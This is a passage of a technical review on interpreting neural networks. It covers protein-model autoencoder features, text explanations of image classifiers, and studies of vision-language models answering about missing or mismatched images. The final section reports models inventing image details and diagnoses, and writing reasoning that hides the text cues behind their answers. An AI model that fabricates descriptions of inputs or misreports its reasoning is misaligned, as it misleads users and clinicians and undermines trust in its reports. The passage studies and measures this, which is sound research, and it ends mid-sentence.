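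Where geometry works, it can distinguish features that share a label. Four features in layer 4 matched the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". In one example protein, the first was active at the two ends of a region rich in helices, the second in the middle of that region, the third in the links between helical regions, and the fourth in the next helical region. On 80.6% of the proteins they shared, the features' active positions didn't overlap. A test like Claude's, which predicts only the highest activity in each protein, could give all four features the same good score for that label.

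Setlur and colleagues also tested their classifiers on proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, which often have no annotations. In layer 4, 376 features (3.7%) had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on these proteins. One feature is active where two strongly twisted regions of beta sheet (a flat arrangement of neighbouring strands) meet at a turn. The classifier scored 0.62 for this feature on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six families of environmental proteins. So a few geometric labels also work on proteins that nobody has named, which is good evidence that these labels don't just identify protein families.

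The shapes mostly come from AlphaFold, another neural network, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular. They checked a small set against structures determined by experiment. Their method produces a set of weights on 44 measurements, which someone still has to turn into a phrase like "twisted beta sheet".

GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature in the much larger ESMC-6B. Biohub, which released the model's autoencoders, calls the features "interpretable units of functional organization". Hu and colleagues list the descriptions by category, including 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for ligand-binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function. The eleven categories they name cover all but 271 of the 16,384 features, a much larger share than the share of InterPLM's features that matched Swiss-Prot. A larger model may well have clearer features, but a language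 model that has to describe every feature will produce a description whether or not a good one exists.

Hu and colleagues' main experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5's descriptions of the features are accurate. They predicted an enzyme's class from its 64 most active features and were right for 78.9% of test proteins, compared with 80.5% for BLAST. The classifier used the features' activity, not their descriptions, so its accuracy would be the same if every description were wrong. The descriptions fit the chemistry in places. For example, the description of the feature most informative about hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, refers to a catalytic site typical of many hydrolases. Hu and colleagues concede that GPT-5 may have made errors or oversimplified, and recommend that experts check the most important descriptions.

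Sometimes the features that matter most are the hardest to name. Migliorini and colleagues used 291 of PairSAE's 16,384 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a protein and a small molecule bind, and accounted for 53% of the variation. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule, and the researchers could not assign them concepts because the databases contain so few annotations for such molecules. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments, reports that working out what a feature means physically still relies heavily on experts. Some of its features pointed to previously uncharacterised residues that may stabilise the protein.

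Features that match no known biology may reflect real patterns that nobody has documented, or accidents of the training data. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of tools for interpreting genetic variants, makes this point about genome models, where one such accident is a difference in GC content, the share of the letters G and C in the DNA. One could check whether a feature depends on GC content by giving the model shuffled DNA with the same GC content. If the feature stays active, it probably doesn't respond to a specific biological element. Evo 2's "prophage" feature behaves unevenly across genomes, so even features with familiar names need checking in more than one genome.

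### Steering and laboratory tests

One way to test whether the model uses a feature is *steering*, which means setting the feature to a chosen value and observing how the output changes.

Simon and Zou steered three features that respond to glycine at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. When they raised the features' activity only at the visible glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. In a longer sequence, the effect of the collagen features recurred every three places and faded around the fifth hidden position.

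Claude had labelled one of these three features as responding to the glycine repeats of collagen and to GTP-binding motifs, with a correlation of 0.76. The steering experiment supports the collagen part of the label but didn't test the GTP part. Simon and Zou tried only a few simple sequences, and chose this pattern because its effect is easy to measure. The reviewers on PREreview asked for a harder case, such as steering the model towards a whole family of kinases.

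Later studies steer towards more complex properties, which are harder to verify. Setlur and colleagues weakened a feature related to the distance along the chain between amino acids that touch, and ESM-2's predicted contacts changed in proportion. In a test of 200 features, many changed the expected aspect of the predicted contacts more than control features did. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steers features of a larger ESM-2 model, which underlies the structure predictor ESMFold, to control properties of the protein's structure.

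Liu and colleagues hid half the amino acids in seven proteins and had ESM-2 fill them in, both with and without a ProtSAE feature switched on. With the feature on, the proteins were closer in predicted shape to natural proteins that have the intended function. One protein steered towards "DNA-binding transcription repressor activity" closely resembled a natural protein with that annotation, although only 30% of their sequences matched. But proteins with similar shapes can have different functions, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the new protein would bind DNA or repress a gene.

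Only a laboratory experiment could establish that, and none of the steering results above includes one. Hu and colleagues also haven't tested any of the 169,859 possible enzymes they list. They found these candidates by searching for keywords in domain annotations, not by using GPT-5's descriptions.

InterPLM makes a suggestion specific enough to test. Simon and Zou used the positions where a feature is most active to propose where some bacterial glycosyltransferases bind their sugar and a magnesium ion, although Swiss-Prot marks no binding sites there. A laboratory could replace the amino acids at the proposed sites and measure whether the enzymes still bind both. If they did, the proposed sites would probably be wrong, but the feature's label could still accurately describe what ESM-2 represents.

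## Do text explanations give an image classifier's real reasons?

An image classifier outputs only a category, such as "volcano". To get a reason in words, researchers usually attach a second model, often the language model GPT-2, and train it on explanations that people wrote for similar pictures. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, object that this second model learns what annotators would say, not what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg made this point about training on human explanations, and the paper applies it to image classifiers.

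Sammani and Deligiannis used four trained explainers as baselines for many different classifiers. They scored each text with CLIP on how well it matched its image. Each explainer got exactly the same score whichever classifier it was supposed to explain, which suggests that it wrote the same texts for all of them.

### Translating a frozen classifier's features

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) leaves the classifier unchanged and translates its internal features into words. The classifier cuts an image into patches and produces 577 embeddings of 768 numbers each. A three-layer translator network converts these into input for a frozen language model. Taghanaki and colleagues trained only the translator, using 14 million captioned images, to make the language model more likely to produce each image's caption. For a new image, the system samples 1,000 sentences and reports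 the most frequent words, on the theory that a hallucinated word is unlikely to appear in most of them.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because captions are also human descriptions of pictures. Sammani and Deligiannis make the same complaint about DeViL, a similar system. Counting words doesn't remove the language prior either, because a word that is common in captions may appear in most of the 1,000 sentences anyway.

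Taghanaki and colleagues report three faithfulness tests. In one, they hid the main object and looked at images that the classifier still labelled as before. For a hidden steam locomotive, the frequent words in the explanations included "smoke", "train" and "track". In another, people usually judged that the words matched the image and the classifier's label. But a good caption would also pass both tests.

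The remaining test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Taghanaki and colleagues translated the internal state from which it draws a picture into words, then compared that text with captions of the finished picture. Over 26 categories, the average similarity between the embeddings of the two texts was 0.85 out of 1. The translator can therefore recover information that a network encodes. However, Taghanaki and colleagues give no baseline, and captions of two different kitchens might also score highly.

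The best evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. For waterbirds in the training set, TExplain produced "water" more often than "bird". Taghanaki and colleagues took the training images whose top word wasn't "bird", masked the region matching that word, and trained the classifier further on them. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% after random masking. MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training image and uses no words, reached 95.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. The words helped find the problem images, but an ordinary captioner, which the comparison doesn't include, would have mentioned the water too.

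### Using the classifier's own class vectors

Sammani and Deligiannis avoid captions by starting from the classifier's last layer. This layer stores a fixed vector w for each class and compares it with the image's feature vector f:

score(class) = f · w(class)

Each w has a known name, so the names and vectors can serve as training data. Sammani and Deligiannis train a small network to turn the text embedding of "an image of a tench" into a vector ŵ close to the classifier's own vector for tench, a freshwater fish. The loss for each class is

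loss = 1 − cos(ŵ, w)

Training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes takes about ten seconds. The network can then map any phrase to a vector in the classifier's space. To write an explanation, GPT-2 generates 512 possible next words at each step, and the method steers it towards sentences whose vectors are close to f. The method repeats this 20 times, and CLIP selects the sentence that best fits the image.

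One classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation mentioned "a bright red glow". Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the classifier is sensitive to shifts in colour. This is a plausible guess that they could have checked by recolouring the photograph.

In the first test, the mapping was trained on 900 classes and then used to classify images from the other 100. With ResNet-50 as the classifier and all 1,000 class names as candidates, the correct name came first for 33.3% of images, compared with 13.0% for an earlier method. For some stronger classifiers, it was only about 10%. With only the 100 new names as candidates, accuracy was mostly between 40% and 60%, so the mapping places new phrases in roughly the right region.

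The tests of the explanations themselves are less encouraging. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well the text fits the image. To measure feature similarity, the researchers use Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the explanation, then compare the classifier's features for that image with its features for the original.

| Classifier | CLIP score, trained explainers | CLIP score, new method | Feature similarity, trained explainers | Feature similarity, new method |
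|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.6 | 0.703–0.710 | 0.708 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.6 | 0.588–0.591 | 0.588 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.9 | 0.440–0.450 | 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 28.4–28.5 | 30.2 | 0.354–0.362 | 0.314 |

The higher CLIP scores mean little, because CLIP had already selected the sentence, and its scores measure how well the sentence fits the image rather than the classifier. The new method only matches the trained explainers or does worse on feature similarity, the one measure here that uses the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis reply that cosine similarity compares only the direction of two vectors and is a poor measure of meaning, but their own method relies on it both to train the mapping and to guide GPT-2.

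Learning from class names alone also brings in associations from language. One explanation says that a jellyfish "glows". The researchers found that most jellyfish in the training images glow, and concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut. But text about jellyfish often mentions glowing, so "glow" may score well for any image that the classifier places near "jellyfish". Comparing the scores for jellyfish that glow and jellyfish that don't would help to distinguish a learned shortcut from an association in language.

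### Isolating the features behind a decision

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto argue in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* that methods that translate all of an image's features describe what is visible rather than what drove the prediction. For a photograph of a cat on cushions, the earlier method Text-to-Concept explained the label "cat" with "cushions", while their 2026 system, TEXTER, explained it with "whisker spots".

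TEXTER first estimates how much each unit contributed to the class score:

contribution of unit j = zⱼ × average slope of the score with respect to zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the unit's activity, and the average is over steps that take all units from zero activity to their actual activity. If the score is 3z₁ + 0.5z₂, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4, the contributions are 3 and 2, so the first unit contributes more even though the second is more active.

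TEXTER keeps the six largest contributors and generates a "concept image" that activates them as strongly as possible. It linearly maps the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's space, where it picks the three closest descriptions from a list. The list contains 100 descriptions of the predicted class from GPT-3.5 and 30 that a vision-language model generates from the photograph.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the concept images preserve the original prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 gave the concept image the same label as the photograph 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but 99% when TEXTER used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units. The selected features are therefore usually sufficient to produce the label, though some agreement is expected, because an image optimised to excite features that favour "cat"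 should be classified as a cat.

They then scored the descriptions against the concept images, using 100 photographs that often contained several objects. For ResNet-50, feature similarity was 0.638 for TEXTER, 0.603 for Text-to-Concept and 0.587 for descriptions picked at random from the list. TEXTER has an advantage because it chose its descriptions to match those same concept images. Since even random picks scored 0.587, much of the similarity probably comes from the list itself. Most of its entries describe the predicted class, so "whisker spots" was a likely answer for a cat whatever the classifier had used.

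TEXTER can also explain a class the model did not predict. When a classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" as evidence for the insect and "venomous look" as evidence for the snake. Such contrasts might help a developer, but they also show how easily the method finds a reason for either answer. Deleting the parts of the image that an explanation names is a better test, and Yamauchi and colleagues include such a test in an appendix.

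The map into CLIP's space, which TEXTER takes from Text-to-Concept, is also disputed. *Unlocking Open-Set Language Accessibility in Vision Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) argues that a map trained to reproduce CLIP's embeddings mostly reveals how CLIP represents the image. Its method instead maps the classifier's features into a text encoder's space and trains the map to reproduce the classifier's own probabilities for every class. This keeps the predictions close to the original classifier's, but the map still learns only from class names.

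### Feeding text to the classifier

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, Hao Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests a classifier with text instead of translating the classifier into words. Its method, DrML, trains a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and then gives it text embeddings in place of image embeddings. A developer can ask how the classifier would treat "a waterbird in a forest" without having such a photograph.

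This should fail because of the modality gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues show when it doesn't. Suppose an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption always differ by the same vector g. A linear classifier with weights w then gives

w · x = w · y + w · g

If w is perpendicular to g, the last term is zero and the image and caption get the same score. All images have the same value along g, so that direction can't help separate them, and a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights tends to give it no weight. Zhang and colleagues prove this for one type of linear classifier, assuming that the embeddings otherwise vary only in directions perpendicular to g.

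In practice, the gap between image and text embeddings is nearly constant across classes but not across individual images. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the cosine similarity between each gap and the average gap was 0.94 for classes and 0.70 for single image–caption pairs. A classifier that detected 80 kinds of object had a macro F1 score of 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting each modality's average embedding from its embeddings raised the caption score to 61.7%.

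The next table compares the accuracy DrML predicted from text with the accuracy on real images. The bird classifier was trained on Waterbirds, and the shape classifier was trained only on orange triangles and green squares.

| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
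| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

DrML's predictions for birds are good, and it also found the two groups of shapes that the classifier gets wrong. But it predicted serious trouble with pink and red triangles, which the classifier recognises almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly identified problem, although their image results contradict this. They do warn that CLIP may embed unfamiliar inputs badly, and that some properties, such as texture and orientation, are hard to put into words.

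Where the transfer holds, DrML can measure a reason directly with a perturbation test in words. Adding "ocean" to descriptions of birds raised the classifier's probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, while adding "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. Further training on text about the difficult groups also raised accuracy on real images of waterbirds on land from 32.3% to 55.6%, so the text had changed the part of the classifier that was causing the errors. However, DrML needs a classifier built on a shared image-text space, and a developer has to think of a concept such as "ocean" before testing it.

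### Classifiers built on written descriptors

Instead of explaining a finished classifier, one can build the reasons into it. Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for the visible features of each class and had CLIP compare an image with phrases such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". The score for a class is the average over its descriptors:

score(class) = mean of similarity(image, "class, which has descriptor")

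One can list the image's similarity to each descriptor, so the prediction seems to come with its reasons. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) doubted that the descriptors caused the improved accuracy. Some descriptors, such as "a sour and spicy smell", don't describe anything visible, and GPT-3 listed "webbed feet" as a descriptor for the dish Peking duck.

Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptors with random words or strings such as "jmhj, !J#m" and called the result WaffleCLIP. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

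| Text given to CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name with its GPT-3 descriptors | 58.56% |
| Class name with one random set of GPT-3 descriptors for all classes | 58.16% |
| Class name with random words and characters | 58.57% |

With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptors were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Using the best-matching descriptor instead of the average lowered accuracy, though one would expect it to help if CLIP were finding the relevant feature. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over many prompts, which gives a steadier estimate of where the class lies in CLIP's space.

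Every prompt also contains the class name, so a high score for "a heron, which has a long beak" is poor evidence that CLIP noticed the beak. The score may mean only that the image looks like a heron. Meaningful text can still improve accuracy. Adding a broad category such as "food" or "land use" to the random prompts raised average accuracy to 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptors as well raised it to 60.21%. Roth and colleagues attribute the descriptors' contribution both to their meaning and to a different kind of structured noise.

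Sammani and Deligiannis use a method that picks out concepts matching an image's features. When they added these concepts to the class names to reconstruct ResNet-50's class vectors, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 73.7%, which they take as evidence that the concepts are faithful. But they averaged 15 concepts and compared the result only with the class name alone, so some of the gain may come from averaging. Using random words in place of the concepts would be a useful control.

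### Concept scores that carry other information

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image for each concept, such as "long beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone, without using the class name as evidence. In principle, the prediction can depend only on the listed concepts.

The scores can still carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the "long beak" score comes from an embedding of the whole image and is slightly higher when there is water in the background. A final layer trained to recognise waterbirds can use this difference. The explanation would then list the beak as the reason for choosing "waterbird", even though the water made the difference.

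Most concept bottleneck models train this final layer from scratch, which, as Sammani and colleagues point out, also disconnects it from the classifier one wanted to explain. They propose a version that needs no such training:

class scores = (f̃ Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ)

Here f̃ is the image's feature vector after they map it into text space, the rows of C are the embeddings of 20,000 common English words, and the rows of U are the embeddings of the class names. The first bracket gives a score for each word, and the second gives the similarity between each word and each class name. If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the formula would return exactly the scores of their reformulated classifier, so they call the model faithful.

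The same algebra shows why leakage remains possible. The 20,000 word scores come from f̃, a vector with far fewer numbers. If the word embeddings span the whole space, one can reconstruct f̃ from the scores, including anything in it that no word describes, so the bottleneck blocks nothing. The second bracket involves neither the image nor the original classifier, so the weight of "orange" for "goldfish" depends only on how a text encoder relates the two words. So although the words add up to the prediction, each one isn't necessarily a reason for it.

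### A medical classifier as a list of words

Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, look for the general features that a classifier uses, not the reason for a single prediction. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to separate malignant from benign breast masses and skin lesions. They then approximated each classifier's weight vector β with the embeddings of 14 general adjectives:

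β ≈ c₁ × "round" + c₂ × "coarse" + c₃ × "large" + …

A positive c means the word points towards "malignant". For breast masses, the top words were "asymmetric" and "large" for malignant, and "round" and "symmetric" for benign, which agrees with clinical practice. For skin lesions, "low contrast" and "coarse" pointed towards malignant, but "asymmetric" pointed towards benign, contrary to what doctors look for.

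The word-based vector approximates the real β very loosely. Their cosine similarity was 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions, so the words account for only about 1% of β's squared length. CLIP's standard vision transformers use embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers, so 14 random directions would account for more on average, either 2.7% (14/512) or 1.8% (14/768). The words might still capture the directions that matter most for real images, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report how well the word-based vector classifies them.

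One experiment tested whether the words help people. Twelve volunteers without medical training classified 50 skin lesions, then did so again after seeing the top three words for each category. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. On breast masses, volunteers stayed near chance, at 48.4% before seeing the words and 52.4% after. The skin result suggests that the words are partly correct about melanoma, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses them. No group received words from a textbook or a random list for comparison.

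The method was more useful for finding possible shortcuts in the two public datasets. Doctors often mark a suspicious skin lesion with ink, so Agarwal and colleagues added "marker" to the list. They ranked the images by how much better "marker" fitted each one than expected from the other words. Of the top 10%, 45% were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. Some of the top-ranked images contained rulers instead of ink. For mammograms they added "clip", after the metal clips that doctors leave at the site of a biopsy, and found a smaller difference (57% against 50%).

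These percentages come from the diagnoses, so the link between marks and cancer in the skin dataset doesn't depend on how well the words describe the classifier. It is less certain whether the classifier uses that link. "Marker" received a weight of 0.11, similar to the other top words for malignancy, but that weight comes from the same loose approximation. Digitally removing the ink from the photographs and rerunning the classifier would show whether it relies on the marks.

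## Do vision-language models describe the image they are given?

A vision-language model such as GPT-5 takes an image and a question and writes an answer, often with reasoning about what the image shows. The simplest way to test whether that text depends on the image is to leave the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most of the answers still described an image. The paper calls this a *mirage*, meaning a confident description of an input the model never received.

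### Describing a missing image

Asadi and colleagues assembled 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question without an image and had GPT-5 judge whether the reply mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

The tested models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had an average mirage rate above 60%. Course notes from the University of Virginia list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

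The invented details can be specific. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described textbook features of the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

These rates depend on the prompt. A question like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rates for most models reached 90–100%. The companies' chat apps pointed out the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed that difference. An automated system could easily produce such a prompt after a failed upload.

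To study invented medical findings, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any image. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, though these two were among the most common single outcomes. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This bias towards disease was observed in one model with one prompt, in which the model was falsely told that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". In the other test, GPT-5 was asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that the bias comes from the training data, because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

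### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were 70–80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

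The mirage score makes the text look more informative than it is, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. In this test, for example, the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions. If a model gets 70% right with the images, tossing a coin without them would get about 50% right, for a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%.

On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a mirage score of 67%. Guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the score to about 53% (23.9/45.5). GPT-5.1 can therefore achieve much of its accuracy from the text alone, but less than the 67% score suggests.

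Models also differ more than the averages suggest. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models each answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's counts give mirage scores of only 47–55%. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it answered 32% of questions correctly without images, and adding the images raised its accuracy by 37 points. This conflicts with the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, although the counts may come from a separate run.

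Models answer some questions correctly without images by using medical knowledge, since many questions include a case history. They may answer others correctly because those questions leaked into the training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about how those datasets are built.

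### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already learned the test answers. On held-out questions, the trained model outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

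We can learn little about skill at reading X-rays from this result, because the model never received one. Its advantage came from training on many questions from the same source, from which it could learn which findings are common and what correct options tend to look like. Asadi and colleagues also mention patterns left by the language models that help write such datasets. To find out how much the X-rays add, one could train a vision-language model of similar size on the same questions, once with the images and once without.

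The text-only model also wrote explanations, and Asadi and colleagues could not distinguish some of them from the reference explanations. So a fluent description of a shadow in the left lung is not evidence that the model used an X-ray to reach its answer.

The same problem affects the reasoning that frontier models write out. When given no image, these models rarely mentioned the textual cues that may have led to an answer, and described an image in which that answer would be right. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given a real image. The answer can still be correct, so checking it against the answer key doesn't reveal the problem.

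### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model was less accurate on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, accuracy with the instruction was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

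Asadi and colleagues infer that the model answers conservatively from the obvious content of the question when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if there were an image.

This is possible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The added instruction combined a notice that the image was missing with requests for a guess and written reasons. It also followed a system prompt to answer from the image. Changing one part at a time would show which lowered accuracy. In any case, benchmark designers who rely on the guessing prompt will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

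### What the images add

None of these results shows that models ignore images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim this. Their method for cleaning benchmarks, B-Clean, provides evidence that models use images. It removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, then tests the models on the remaining questions with the images.

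| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

Every model got all of these questions wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 20–25%. The models therefore used the images on MMMU-Pro and, to a lesser extent, on MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, they scored no better than guessing.

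Asadi and colleagues emphasise how far accuracy fell from its level on the full benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, for example, dropped from 61.5%. Some of that drop comes from the method, which removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck as well as questions that the text gives away. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five other models and flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing.

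Ahmed and colleagues also measured directly how much images help. They gave 4,751 questions, with and without the images, to two open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The table shows average accuracy on eight of their ten datasets.

| Dataset | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% |
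| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays from VQA-RAD | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41% | 43% |

These models clearly read the documents they receive. The small gains on the last two datasets may be partly due to Ahmed and colleagues' limit on answer length. In Asadi and colleagues' test, which allowed long reasoning, the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on MedXpertQA-MM by 40 points. GPT-5.5's results are also weak evidence, since 79% of its replies without an image were empty.

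The models were more likely to object to a missing image on benchmarks where the image mattered. They objected in 49% of cases on TextVQA and 43% on DocVQA, but only 3% on MedXpertQA-MM and almost never on MicroVQA. The mirage rate therefore depends partly on the questions.

### Blank and mismatched images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some newer than those in the original study. It paired each question with the right image, a different image from the same dataset, an image from another dataset, or a plain black image. An ordinary prompt asked only for an answer, and a second prompt also asked the model to label the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank.

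Miah and colleagues report mirages as a share of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The figures in the table are their rates divided by 0.75, which gives the share of unsuitable images that each model accepted.

| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Labelled the image as related |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
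| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6% | 79% |

The rates in the first column are probably too high. The judge for these answers checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a reply that correctly described the wrong picture could count as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar judge with one that also received a caption of the image. For their untrained models, mirage rates were 70–98% without the caption and 45–88% with it. The model names are also uncertain, because Miah and colleagues appear to call the same two commercial models Claude-Opus-4 and GPT-4.1 in another table.

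Even so, the difference between the columns is large. Most of these models can usually recognise an unsuitable image when asked about it, but they answer anyway when they aren't asked. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision mostly failed to recognise one even when asked.

### Lost in the encoder or unused?

A description can fail to match the image because the encoder discarded the relevant detail, or because the language model received it and didn't use it. Information about whether an image is suitable at all often reaches the language model. Miah and colleagues trained a probe on the language-model activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probe distinguished related from unrelated images with an AUROC of 0.903, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own labels reached 0.824. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered almost regardless of the image.

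This result doesn't show that fine details survive, because recognising that a street scene doesn't fit a question about lungs is much easier than finding a small fracture. Miah and colleagues' own detector, which measures how well parts of an image match the question in CLIP's shared space, scored 0.497 at telling the right ReXVQA X-ray from another.

That could mean CLIP loses the details that distinguish one chest X-ray from another, but the test may be partly unfair, because a question such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?" fits any patient's chest X-ray equally well. A better test would be whether a probe can find a fracture or fluid in the embeddings when the model's description misses it.

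Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs in a model's activity that it was answering as if the image weren't there. They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Because one can't observe directly whether a model is ignoring an image, they ran each question with and without it and labelled the answers as follows:

- An answer was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times.
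- It was "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said that it couldn't answer.

These labels are rough, since an image may only confirm what the text already suggested. To keep the probe from relying on the topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues paired versions of the same question that had the same image and slightly different wording but had received different labels.

On VQA-RAD, where guessing gives 50%, linear probes were right in 75% of cases with Ovis and 72% with Qwen. On the other two benchmarks, they were right in 57–68%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the answer scored 45–67%, always below the corresponding probe but once by only about a point. The probes therefore detect some signal beyond the wording, but it is too weak to identify individual mirages reliably.

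Another probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, reached 97% on VQA-RAD with Ovis. Much of that success may be circular, because the activity without the image covers the model's reply, and the label depends on whether that reply was a refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no mirage signal in the vision encoder or projector. Their paired examples use the same image with differently worded questions, and these parts process the image before the model combines it with the question. The output of both parts is therefore the same for either wording and can't explain why only one led to a mirage. This means the finding doesn't show whether either part preserves visual detail.

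They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, the question leads it to form an internal representation of a false image. To measure how much the text helps, they calculate

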